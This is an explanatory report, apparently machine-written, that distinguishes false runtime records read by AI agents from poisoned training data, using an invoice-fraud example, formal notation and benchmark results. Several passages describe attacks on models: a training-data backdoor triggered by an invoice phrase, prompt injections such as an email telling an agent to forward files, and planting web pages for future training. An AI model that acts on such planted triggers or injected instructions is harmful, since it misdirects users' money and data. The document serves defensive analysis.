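# Inference-time data integrity: false records at runtime as a separate problem from poisoned training data

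## How an agent takes in data, and how that data goes wrong

Inference-time data integrity concerns whether the information an AI system reads while it works is true, current and about the right thing. Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it. The subject matters most for AI agents, programs in which a language model searches the web, queries databases, edits files or moves money on somebody's behalf. An agent looks up much of the information it needs as it works. If a database holds the wrong account number, a well-trained agent can read the number correctly, reason soundly from it and send a payment to a stranger.

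In this report, runtime data means whatever an agent reads while doing a task, including search results, retrieved documents, database entries, stored memories, sensor readings and reports from other agents. A record is one item of runtime data that states something about the world. A record is corrupted if its content is false or no longer applies, whether because of an attack, an error or age.

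### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop on their own. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program around the model, known as the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request to call a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

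A model's context is the text it receives at each step. Codex sends the full history with every request, so the model has no other memory of the job. What a tool sends back, called the tool return, is added to the same running text as the user's instructions and the model's own earlier output. In Bolin's example, the item that carries a tool return has three fields: its type, an identifier that links it to the call, and the output itself. No field records who entered the underlying data or when. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains that a tool failure, too, reaches the model only as text in the history.

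Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of online-shopping tasks, write the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the agent $A$ has the user's query $q$, the history so far $h_t$ and the set of tools $\mathcal{T}$, and from these it picks an action:

$$a_t = A(q, h_t, \mathcal{T})$$

The environment $E$ carries out that action and sends back an observation, $o_t = E(a_t)$. A last equation attaches the pair to the end of the history, which the agent will read at the next step:

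$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Suppose the correct return at step $j$ is $o_j^{\star}$, but the tool sends $\tilde{o}_j$ instead. The agent still adds $\tilde{o}_j$ to its history, as in the last equation, and every later action depends on it. Zhang and colleagues call $\tilde{o}_j$ a silent error when it differs from $o_j^{\star}$ in a way that matters to the task, yet looks plausible, fits the expected format and comes with no failure signal. Across the ten models they tested, one silent error in the history roughly halved task success compared with the correct value.

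### Weights and context

A language model stores what it has learned about language and the world in general in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as turning a static model into a dynamic agent by giving it access to fresh data. An agent therefore relies on both what its model learned in training and the data it reads anew at every step, and either can contain errors.

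If a model learns the wrong currency for a country during training, every copy of the model has that error in every conversation until someone retrains it or puts a correction in its context. If the weights are sound but a currency tool returns a wrong exchange rate, the error affects only the runs that read that rate, and correcting the rate table fixes later runs. Errors can enter the weights by accident or through training-data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. Introducing an error into the context requires no access to training.

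A model's weights and the records an agent reads at runtime also hold different kinds of facts. A supplier's account number or this morning's stock level is too private or too recent to be in the weights. A model may have learned that prices seldom rise a hundredfold in a month, so it has some reason to suspect an invoice that implies they did. But it cannot have learned which of two account numbers belongs to a particular plumbing firm, so the agent can check that kind of fact only against another record.

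*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, explains AI agents in terms of a loop that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. For an agent, the context supplies the observations and training does much of the orienting. Raghavan and Schneier argue that stopping models from hallucinating, or making things up, would not be enough, since an agent that interprets its inputs accurately can still be "fully corrupt" if the inputs are. They add that physics limited what a pilot's radar could show, so fooling it took stealth or jamming, whereas anyone can type any number into a text field. The essay contains no measurements, though this point hardly needs them.

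### What integrity means

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), availability (the system is running when people need it) and integrity. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists some two dozen definitions of *integrity*. Most require only that nobody has altered the data without authority since its creation. A few also require that the data be accurate or agree with its source documents.

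An agent needs the wider sense of integrity. If an authorised clerk types a wrong amount and the database stores it, the amount still has integrity in the narrow sense, and a checksum (a short code computed from the data, which changes if the data does) will confirm that it hasn't changed since. In *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer extend the term to cover the accuracy, completeness and quality of data from collection onwards. One definition in the NIST glossary, written for satellite navigation and similar services, is closer still to what an agent could use. It defines integrity as the trust that users can place in the correctness of the information, including timely warnings when they should not rely on it.

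Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* divides data integrity into four kinds. Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of incoming data. It failed on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, when a faulty sensor led the flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. Processing integrity means that a system transforms its inputs correctly. In 2003, a control-room process in the North American power grid failed to refresh properly, and the blackout that followed affected 55 million people. Storage integrity covers data at rest and in transmission. In 2023, the US aviation authority halted all departing flights because of a corrupted database file. Contextual integrity means that data flows only where people would expect it to. The essay's example of a violation is a smart speaker that turns family conversation into advertising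 profiles.

That last kind is somewhat different, because what the speaker overheard may be entirely accurate and the wrong lies in how it is used. The other three directly concern whether a record is true, though they overlap, since the essay lists scams with cloned voices under both input and processing. They also sort failures by where in the system something broke, which an agent seldom sees. It sees a record, and the same fault can have several origins. For example, an old value can remain because a process failed to refresh or because a clerk forgot an update.

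### How a record becomes corrupted

Many false records were once true. Prices change, people move or stock sells out, but the database entry stays the same. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, a workbench for injecting faults into an agent's tools, treat a value that is a week out of date as an ordinary hazard of deployment. On the weakest agent they tested, a rule to retry the call raised success after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%. Success with stale data stayed around 30–40% whatever they tried, probably because a second call to an outdated store returns the same outdated value. Zhang and colleagues list staleness among their seven types of silent error but leave it out of their benchmark, arguing that an agent cannot recognise an old value without earlier or dated evidence to compare it with.

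Data can be out of date within seconds. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies actions that succeed even though the agent receives an error, a timeout or a reading taken before the change went through. If a transfer has left the account but the status still reads "unpaid", the agent may pay a second time.

In other cases the value is correct but belongs to something else. For example, when two firms have nearly the same name, a lookup may return the wrong firm's tax number. Zhang and colleagues call this an entity near-duplicate. Schneier on Security recounts a bug of this sort in ChatGPT in 2023, when users found other people's conversations in their own histories.

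Units and arithmetic are another old source of errors. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software produced thruster data in pound-seconds and another's read it as newton-seconds. In February 2026, an employee of the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb entered bitcoin instead of won when paying promotional rewards. The exchange credited about 620,000 bitcoins to 249 users, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026). No AI was involved, but an agent reading those balances a minute later would have found correctly formatted numbers in the right field.

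Agents also do their own calculations and pass on the results. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent had scored zero and found that in 405 of them, about 70%, the output was wrong but looked normal to whoever read it next. Because the sample included only failed runs, this figure does not show how often the agent's results are wrong overall.

A retrieved page may be false because its author was mistaken, joking, or selling something. An agent searching for a supplier's payment details can land on a copycat site written as fluently as the original. A company's own document store can also contain an outdated price list that nobody deleted.

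Stored memories are records too, and they outlast the task that produced them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so a long job forces the harness to condense the history. Anthropic describes two common methods: replacing the history with a summary, and having the agent write notes to a file that it reads back later. Either can preserve an error or create one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, gives the example of a summary written months ago that overrides fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher. It also warns that condensing can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, while the summary still reads well. Once stored, an error that would have disappeared with the context at the end of the task becomes nearly as durable as one in the model's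 weights.

Reports from other agents raise a similar difficulty. In a setup Anthropic describes, a lead agent gives subtasks to helpers. Each helper may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and return a summary of one or two thousand. The lead agent never sees the rest. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs, each with a deliberately planted tool fault, and between 6% and 26% of the runs ended in a wrong answer asserted as fact. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, where not every task involves a faulty tool. But a lead agent that received one of those answers would see a confident statement and no sign that a tool had failed.

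Finally, someone may have forged the record. A forged record contains a falsehood, which the agent acts on while doing its normal job. This differs from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data and the agent takes them for commands. Criminals have long used forged records against human bookkeepers. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) classes invoice and mandate scams as "malicious redirection", in which the victim means to pay a real creditor but pays the criminal instead. In a typical case, described in Today's Conveyancer's *Redirected invoice scams down, but fraud remains ‘a national security threat’*, the criminal breaks into an email account, poses as the solicitor and says the bank details have changed. Such scams cost British victims £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest figure since 2020. The broader American category, business email compromise, in which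 criminals impersonate or take over a firm's email to obtain payments, accounted for $3 billion of the 2025 losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3.

### An invoice for 48,000

An employee might ask an agent that pays the company's bills to settle a supplier's latest invoice. The agent queries the accounts database, which returns a record with an amount of 48,000 and a bank account the company has never paid into. The supplier's earlier invoices were all near 480. The agent has a tool that sends bank transfers, so it could make the payment in the next turn of its loop.

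Both oddities could have innocent explanations. Suppliers do change banks, and this one may have delivered an unusually large order. The amount is also exactly a hundred times the usual one, which happens when one system stores money in hundredths (480.00 as 48,000 cents) and another reads the figure as whole units. In that case the correct payment would be 480, and the agent would overpay by 47,520. Or a clerk may have attached a similarly named firm's invoice to this supplier's file, which would explain both the amount and the account. Fraud would also explain both, since a criminal who can change the account has good reason to raise the amount.

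The agent sees the same two fields, an amount and an account number, whether the record contains an honest mistake or a fraud, but the consequences are very different. If the supplier has moved banks and the amount is off by two decimal places, the excess goes to a known business that can return it. If a criminal supplied the account number, much of the money may be gone for good. UK Finance reports that businesses and other non-personal customers lost £75.6 million in 2025 to authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into approving a payment. They got £34.6 million of it back, a little under half.

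## Why false runtime data is a different problem from poisoned training data

A payment can go to the wrong account because the model has a fault or because it read a false record. The two failures look the same on a bank statement, and people call both "poisoning". But poisoned training data changes the model, while false runtime data changes its input, and most of the practical differences follow from that.

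### The formal difference

Let $\theta$ be a model's weights and $D$ its training data, so that $\theta = \mathrm{Train}(D)$. The trained agent is a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule that turns what the agent has read into an action. We omit the query and the history from the notation, so an agent that reads a correct observation $o$ takes the action $a = \pi_\theta(o)$.

Training-data poisoning adds bad examples to $D$ and so produces different weights:

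$$\theta' = \mathrm{Train}(D \cup D_{\text{bad}}), \qquad a' = \pi_{\theta'}(o)$$

Here the observation is correct and the policy is wrong. A corrupted record leaves the weights as they were, but the agent reads $\tilde{o}$ in place of $o$:

$$\tilde{a} = \pi_\theta(\tilde{o})$$

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks and defences, draw the line in the same place. Poisoning intervenes during training, they write, whereas test-time attacks alter the inputs of a model already in use. Their full definition of poisoning nests one optimisation problem inside another. The developer's training run picks the weights that minimise the training loss on clean and poisoned examples together:

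$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(\theta;\ D_{\text{clean}} \cup \{(x'_j, y'_j)\}_{j=1}^{m}\big)$$

The attacker chooses the $m$ poisoned examples so that the resulting $\theta^{*}$ does well on the attacker's objective, and keeps each example within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a clean one so that it doesn't stand out. This requires predicting how the examples will affect someone else's training run. Forging a record is much easier, because the forger only needs a value that the agent will accept. False records can also come from honest mistakes, which involve no planning.

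The equations imply a way to tell a false record from poisoned training data after something has gone wrong. Investigators can give the same record to a model from another developer. If that model makes the same mistake, the record is probably at fault. Giving the original model a corrected record is a less reliable test because the model may have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. If the trigger was in the record, replacing the record removes it, and the poisoned model will look sound.

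Training can also do only so much about false records. Suppose that in one case a supplier really has changed banks, in another a criminal has altered the supplier's file, and everything in the agent's context is identical in both. Because the agent's action depends only on its context, it will do the same thing in both cases (or choose with the same probabilities) whatever $\theta$ is, so no training can make it pay in one and refuse in the other. It can still do something acceptable in both, such as holding the payment, or look for a further observation that would differ between them. This limit doesn't apply to poisoning, where the correct record was available and a model with clean weights would have acted on it properly.

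### The same wrong payment from two causes

Imagine two companies that each owe a supplier 480. The supplier's real account number ends in 2210. Both companies' agents send the money to an account ending in 7731, which belongs to a criminal.

At the first company, the database is correct. A year earlier, the criminal posted hundreds of worked bookkeeping examples online in which any invoice containing the words "settled under annex C" is paid to the account ending in 7731. Some of these pages ended up in a developer's training data. The criminal knew that the supplier prints those words on its invoices. The agent reads 2210 in the database, but it sees the phrase on the invoice and pays 7731.

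At the second company, the model is sound. The criminal phoned the accounts department, posed as the supplier and had a clerk change the bank details, so the agent reads 7731 and pays that account.

In the first company's logs, the account the agent read differs from the account it paid. A few lines of code comparing the two would have blocked the transfer. At the second company, the same code would have approved the transfer because the two accounts match. The database itself has the wrong account for the supplier, and the agent's log contains only what was in the database. The company will probably find out when the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid.

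Switching to another model solves the first company's problem but not the second's, because any new agent or human clerk working from the second company's file would also read 7731. The second company can solve its problem by correcting the file. That fix isn't available to the first company, because its file has no error.

### Duration, reach, detection and repair

Poisoning lasts as long as the model's weights do, whereas a false runtime record may last for seconds or for years. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Raghavan and Schneier describe the damage from poisoning as "frozen in the model" and note that an attacker can exploit it years later. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the vulnerability, and later training doesn't reliably remove it either. Wang and Luan cite work in which tiny proportions of poisoned data survived safety training and carried over into subsequent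 updates.

The number of people affected only partly distinguishes the two problems. Raghavan and Schneier warn that one poisoned piece of training data can affect millions of downstream applications, whereas one wrong entry in a company's supplier file affects only that company. But a widely used source, such as a faulty exchange-rate feed, could mislead thousands of agents built on models from many different developers. A false record affects everyone who relies on that source, whatever model they use, so running two models side by side offers very little protection if both read it. Doing so offers some protection against poisoning, which affects only the users of the poisoned model, whatever they read.

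Poisoned training data and false runtime data can also be detected at different times and by different people. A developer can look for poisoned examples before or during training, for instance by discarding examples that the model finds unusually hard to fit or whose labels don't match their content. Wang and Luan judge that most such defences remain largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors and "clean-label" poisoning, in which every example has the correct label and looks ordinary. Still, the developer has the data to examine. Nobody can screen for a false runtime record before the model is released, because the record may not exist yet. It has to be caught by whoever maintains the source, whoever runs the agent, or the agent itself, which can check the record after reading it and before acting on it.

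Defences against poisoning that operate after release can still miss false runtime data. STRIP, a method developed for image recognition, alters an input in various ways and observes the prediction. A normal prediction becomes less certain as the image changes, while one driven by a backdoor trigger stays unusually stable. If someone ran a similar test at the second company by varying the account number in the record, the payment would change accordingly. The test would find nothing because the model is working correctly. Another defence in the survey works for both problems. It compares a model's answers with an outside reference, such as a database of established biomedical facts, and flags implausible answers. This method can catch errors from either the weights or the context, provided that the reference is independent of the error.

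Once someone discovers that a model is poisoned, the developer has to filter the data and retrain the model, or withdraw it. A false record is usually easy to correct, sometimes by changing one number, but the correction does not recover money that has already been sent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from catching the error before the agent acts, either by checking the record against another source or by holding the action until someone has checked it.

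### False facts and hidden instructions

Most research on the security of agents' inputs deals with prompt injection. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe it as one of three ways untrusted data can cause harm. They call it attribution confusion and give the example of an email that tells the agent to forward all files to a stranger. The second is a data flow violation, in which information ends up somewhere it should not, as when passwords that an agent loaded while fixing a program appear in an outgoing email. The third, judgment manipulation, involves no command. For example, an author adds a line to a paper saying that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field, and an AI reviewer gives it a higher score.

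A false record looks like judgment manipulation, since the agent follows its user's instructions throughout and goes wrong only because of what it has read. But the formal definition turns out to be narrower than the name. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the data the agent must read and $J(q,d)$ its decision. An attacker adds content $\delta$ to the data. Judgment integrity requires

$$J(q,\ d \oplus \delta) = J(q,\ d)$$

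for every $\delta$ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. Self-praise does not alter what a paper contributes, so it should not alter the score.

Now let $\delta$ be the false account number. An account number is relevant to a payment, and a correct reasoner with only this record would pay the account it lists. On that reading, the condition doesn't apply, so the definition leaves false facts out. Alternatively, the correct answer could be the account the supplier really holds. The forged number doesn't change which account that is, so the condition would require the agent to pay 2210 when its record lists 7731. The agent can't do that if 2210 appears nowhere in its context.

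Qu and colleagues argue that four conditions are together enough for an agent's actions to reflect its user's intent. Three of them correspond to the three categories above, and the fourth, tool integrity, requires each tool to do only what it advertises. The second company's payment seems to satisfy all four. The user asked for the payment, the account number passed from the accounts database to the bank's payment tool as intended, no rhetoric influenced the decision, and the payment tool did its job. The argument lists every operation an attacker could corrupt, namely reasoning, constructing a tool call, and executing it, but all three can work correctly from a false premise. The paper sets out to define security against attacks on the agent, however, and Qu and colleagues might reasonably say that this attack was on the accounts department instead.

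Existing defences do little to protect judgment, even in the paper's narrower sense. Of the eleven that Qu and colleagues assessed, five protected it partially and six not at all. Some of those five are filters that strip out injected commands but would leave a wrong account number unchanged. CaMeL, a system that received full marks for both instructions and data flow, fixes the agent's sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so nothing written on an invoice can add a step. But the amount and the account number still have to come from the invoice, so they pass into the planned payment as values. The paper explains that this is hard to avoid because an agent still needs the evidence its decision depends on, even when the system separates commands from data.

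Commands and facts are not always easy to tell apart. "Please remit to the account below" is grammatically an instruction, but on an ordinary invoice it also states where the supplier banks. A user who asks the agent to pay the invoice has in effect authorised it to act on that line. A rule that the agent must treat instructions in documents only as information keeps it from following an emailed instruction to empty the company's account, but doesn't establish whether the information is true.

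### Where the security taxonomies put it

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they occur, and it places poisoning in the training stage. For generative models in use, the main categories are direct prompting attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives through material the model reads. Indirect prompt injection is the closest category for a forged record, although such a record contains no instruction. The taxonomy doesn't cover records that are false by accident, because it classifies only attacks.

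OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. It lists agent goal hijacking, which covers most hidden instructions, separately from memory and context poisoning, which covers false or malicious material in an agent's memory and retrieved documents. The second category is the closest match for a forged record. Another entry, cascading failures, covers a single fault that spreads from agent to agent and comes nearest to including honest mistakes. But OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications in general has a single category for data and model poisoning, which covers both training data and the data used for document search. An organisation working from that list could easily assign poisoned training data and false runtime data to the same team and buy one defence for both.

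Wang and Luan group poisoning with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, because in both cases data corrupts the model's behaviour. They note that the weights stay fixed during a jailbreak, so their grouping also combines attacks on $\theta$ with attacks on $o$. A jailbreak aims to make the model do something its developer prohibited, whereas a false record can lead it to do something permitted, such as paying an invoice.

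### Cases that blur the line

The equations separate the two problems cleanly only if the weights stay fixed and each task starts with an empty context, and many real systems meet neither condition.

| Where the false content sits | Do the weights change? | What ends the error |
|---|---|---|
| A single tool return | No | The end of the task, or a corrected source |
| An agent's stored memory | No | Deleting the entry and anything the agent derived from it |
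| A shared document store | No | Removing the document and any copies |
| Records that a model later learns from | Yes, at the next update | Correction before the update, retraining after it |
| The original training data | Yes | Retraining, or withdrawing the model |

Stored memory removes the clearest difference between the two problems, which is how long they last. Raghavan and Schneier observe that saved histories accumulate compromises and are hard to clean, because an agent that clears its history also loses everything else it needed. A false memory can outlast several models, since a company that upgrades its model normally keeps the memory. The problems still differ in that somebody can open a memory file, read the false sentence and delete it, whereas a training example leaves no single identifiable trace in the weights to delete. This advantage shrinks if the agent has spent months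 writing further notes based on the false one without recording where each note came from.

Many companies give their agents a collection of documents to search, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. By the definitions used here, documents with planted falsehoods are corrupted records, because they don't change the model's weights and removing them restores correct behaviour at once. Security researchers nevertheless commonly call such a collection poisoned, and Raghavan and Schneier themselves write of "poisoned documents" in this sense.

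With continual learning, one problem turns into the other. Suppose a developer periodically updates a model on the logs of its own work, $H_k$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_k,\ H_k), \qquad \tilde{o} \in H_k$$

When a model is retrained on its logs, a false record in this month's logs becomes a bad training example for next month's model. Correcting the source and the log fixes the error only if it is done before the update, because correcting them afterwards doesn't change the weights. Training data can be poisoned in this way without an attacker. Wang and Luan cite studies in which self-updating models drifted towards unsafe behaviour, and others in which fine-tuning data with no explicitly harmful content weakened a model's safety training.

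The open web makes the same connection more slowly. A false page that an agent reads today may be in the training data for the next model. An attacker can plan for this. In an example from Raghavan and Schneier, someone plants coded instructions on easily scraped pages, waits for a new model to learn from them and then triggers the behaviour through ordinary use.

The last hard case is the most serious for the claim that the two problems are distinct. In the equation $\tilde{a} = \pi_\theta(\tilde{o})$, the agent's action depends on $\theta$ as well as $\tilde{o}$. How much an agent trusts a database, whether it notices that an account is new, and whether it stops to ask all depend on its training. Two models might behave identically on every correct record and differ only when a record is false, so tests with clean data would not reveal which model was more likely to believe false records.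 An attacker could also combine the two routes by poisoning a model to trust a particular website and later publishing false records there. Raghavan and Schneier list manipulating models to trust malicious sources among the risks to an agent's decisions.

Whether the policy is "sound" when it acts on a false record therefore depends on what the agent could have known. With the invoice for 48,000, the agent had evidence of a problem, and a better-trained agent might have stopped. But if a new supplier's first invoice has one wrong digit in the account number, even the best-trained agent may have nothing to notice.

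### Is this an alignment problem?

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. The agent that pays 7731 is aligned in a narrow sense, since it was trying to pay the supplier. It is not aligned in the broader sense that people can rely on it to act as they would want, because nobody wants an agent that sends money to whatever account a database entry lists.

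False runtime data fits awkwardly into OpenAI's risk categories. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates misaligned goals from execution errors. Misaligned goals include being misled by a third party, as when a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website. Execution errors include giving the wrong dose of a medicine. An agent that reads a forged dose and repeats it has features of both, because a third party has misled it about a fact while its goal remains what it should be.

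The case for treating false runtime data as an alignment problem rests on the idea that trust is a trained disposition, and developers now publish norms for it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, classes tool results, search results, shared documents and reports from subordinate agents as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. It may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. Under the constitution, honesty also includes calibrated uncertainty, which means holding beliefs with no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports.

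That default is sensible, but it offers little protection against the most damaging false records, which come with no clear evidence of a fault. An agent following it would tend to trust the company's own accounts database, which is much more like an established tool than an unreliable website. The constitution gives a reason not to make the rule stricter. It lists checking in more often than a simple task requires among the habits that would make Claude annoying and less useful, and users would soon abandon an agent that queried every correct record.

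OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. This version has a new section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, according to the German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026). It also asks models to make errors and risks visible to people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new versions and found them philosophically and practically similar, so the more detailed 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide to the company's thinking.

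Under those rules, tool outputs have no authority by default. The model should weigh how far to trust the particular tool call, and OpenAI contrasts an instructions file in the user's current project with a stray text file in a downloads folder. Most of this guidance concerns whether the model should obey what a tool returns. OpenAI says less about whether the model should believe it, though it does tell the model to consider how trustworthy each tool and counterparty is, and to take extra care over actions that are hard to reverse. In one example, an agent opens a company wiki page and finds directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. Under the rules, the agent should ask the user first. The agent can recognise that page as suspicious from general knowledge of security, but that knowledge wouldn't help it spot a false account number for a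 supplier.

Published norms are also only targets. The 2025 document says that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it, and KIberblick quotes the same statement from the 2026 version.

Raghavan and Schneier argue that integrity is "an architecture you choose", and that today's agents lack it because they process everything in their context alike, with no way to mark some of it as more privileged. On this view, training a model to be more careful is not enough, because the model still has no reliable way to tell which inputs to trust. They also propose a trilemma in which an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure, because verifying inputs takes time.

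The essay's architectural point is strong, and the limit on what training can do about false records supports it. The case for the trilemma is weaker, because most of what an agent reads doesn't matter enough to justify a delay. A system can verify the few records that a payment depends on and let the rest through at full speed. The essay also argues that AI systems cannot verify their own integrity, because the verification would rely on the same corrupted mechanisms. This is a good argument about a poisoned model, but a sound model that reads a false record can still reason properly, so a second, independent source may be enough to expose the error.

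A reader commenting under the essay objected to its premise that reliable systems cannot rest on unreliable foundations, because shops and hospitals depend on fallible people and mostly function well. This objection leads to the view that false runtime data is ordinary bad data and that humans are responsible for dealing with it. Accounts departments had wrong bank details on file long before they had AI agents, and they developed remedies such as telephoning a supplier on a known number before changing its details. The developers' documents are compatible with this view. Anthropic holds that businesses building on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use within their platforms, and OpenAI advises developers to give the model enough information about each tool to judge its trustworthiness.

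The weakness of the data-quality view is that the old remedies relied partly on the people whom agents replace. A bookkeeper who has dealt with a plumber for ten years may remember that the plumber banks locally, or may find the new bank details odd and mention them to a colleague. If the company hands payments to an agent, it loses this informal check without deciding to, and the agent may process a month's invoices before anyone reviews them.

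Which view fits best depends on what information the agent had. If it pays the invoice for 48,000 without questioning it, its training failed to make it respond to evidence it had, which can fairly be called an alignment problem in the broad sense. If the system stored the old account number and the name of whoever changed it but never showed them to the agent, the architecture is at fault. If a clerk mistyped a new supplier's details and no other copy exists, the company has a bookkeeping problem that no model could have detected from the record alone.

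## What models do when the data they are given is false

A model can flag a false record only if it has other information that contradicts the record. It often has such information from training. For example, language models learn that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, so a web page that names another animal contradicts their training. Researchers call a disagreement between a model's training and its context a knowledge conflict. Experiments on false data rely heavily on these conflicts because experimenters can test what a model answers without the record, then see whether the record changes the answer.

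### Conflicts between memory and text

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how the size of an error affects a model's response. They gave six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then falsified the documents to varying degrees, multiplying numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10 and shifting years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

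Write $r(q)$ for a model's answer to question $q$ from memory and $r(q \mid c)$ for its answer after reading the context $c$. Context bias is the chance that a false document spoils a correct answer:

$$\text{context bias} = \Pr\big[\,r(q \mid c)\ \text{is wrong}\ \big|\ c\ \text{is wrong and}\ r(q)\ \text{is right}\,\big]$$

A model that ignored every document would get the best possible score on this measure, zero. Wu, Wu and Zou therefore also measured prior bias, the chance that a model answers wrongly when the document is right and the model's memory is wrong.

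When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's false answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, both models gave the document's answer about 90% of the time. So Opus was better at telling correct documents from false ones, and wasn't just resisting documents in general.

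The models that the researchers analysed in detail relied less on a false document when its error was larger. They also relied less on it when they were more confident in their own answer, measured by the probability they assigned to the words of that answer. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, though the correct figure was 30 mg. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it adopted the document's figure both when that was the correct 30 mg and when it was a plausible but wrong 45 mg.

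### Tools that return false answers

*ClashEval* placed the document directly in the prompt. An agent chooses what to search for and whether to search again, which should give it more chances to catch a mistake. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families as agents. They let each agent call a tool as usual, then falsified the part of the tool's output that mattered to the answer.

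The web search test used 418 factual questions. The agent wrote its own queries, and another model rewrote the results to support a planted answer. There were three kinds of planted answer. An agent looking up the chancellor of Germany might read that it is Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor (P1, a plausible answer), 11 (P2, the answer to an unrelated question) or Teslan Fengrave (P3, an invented name).

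Another tool was a sub-agent that summarised documents. P1 replaced a central claim in the summary with a false one. In the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, P1 changed the transformer's mechanism from attention to convolution. P2 kept the true claims and added a false one.

The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. If the true output was $o$, the agent received

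$$\tilde{o} = s \cdot o \cdot r^{d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

Here $d$ and $s$ are each $+1$ or $-1$: $d$ determines whether the number is too large or too small, and $s$ determines whether its sign is kept or flipped. Under P1, $p$ lay between 1 and 100, so the size of the result was wrong by at most a factor of two. Under P2, $p$ went up to 10,000, so the size could be wrong by a factor of up to about a hundred.

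Yang and colleagues report two main rates. The adoption rate is how often the planted content ends up in the agent's final answer, among runs in which the agent received it. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages over the 14 models, in per cent:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption, P1 | Adoption, P2 | Adoption, P3 | Override, P1 |
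|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 12.6 | 36.9 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 27.3 | – | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 24.5 | – | 33.5 |

No model resisted false returns from all three tools. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the P1 numbers from the code executor but 67.7% of the P1 search answers. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but with the faulty executor it reported the wrong number on 60.2% of those.

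The search results only partly fit the pattern from *ClashEval*. A plausible answer was the most persuasive, but an invented one succeeded about three times as often as an unrelated one. Success seems to depend on whether the answer is the right kind of thing, such as a name like "Teslan Fengrave" rather than "11" for a question about a chancellor.

In arithmetic, agents adopted 56.3% of the false P1 results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that flipped it. The adoption rate was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms. Both gaps suggest that agents catch the errors that are easy to check. A company would most want a checker to catch errors in hard calculations, since those are the ones people give to computers.

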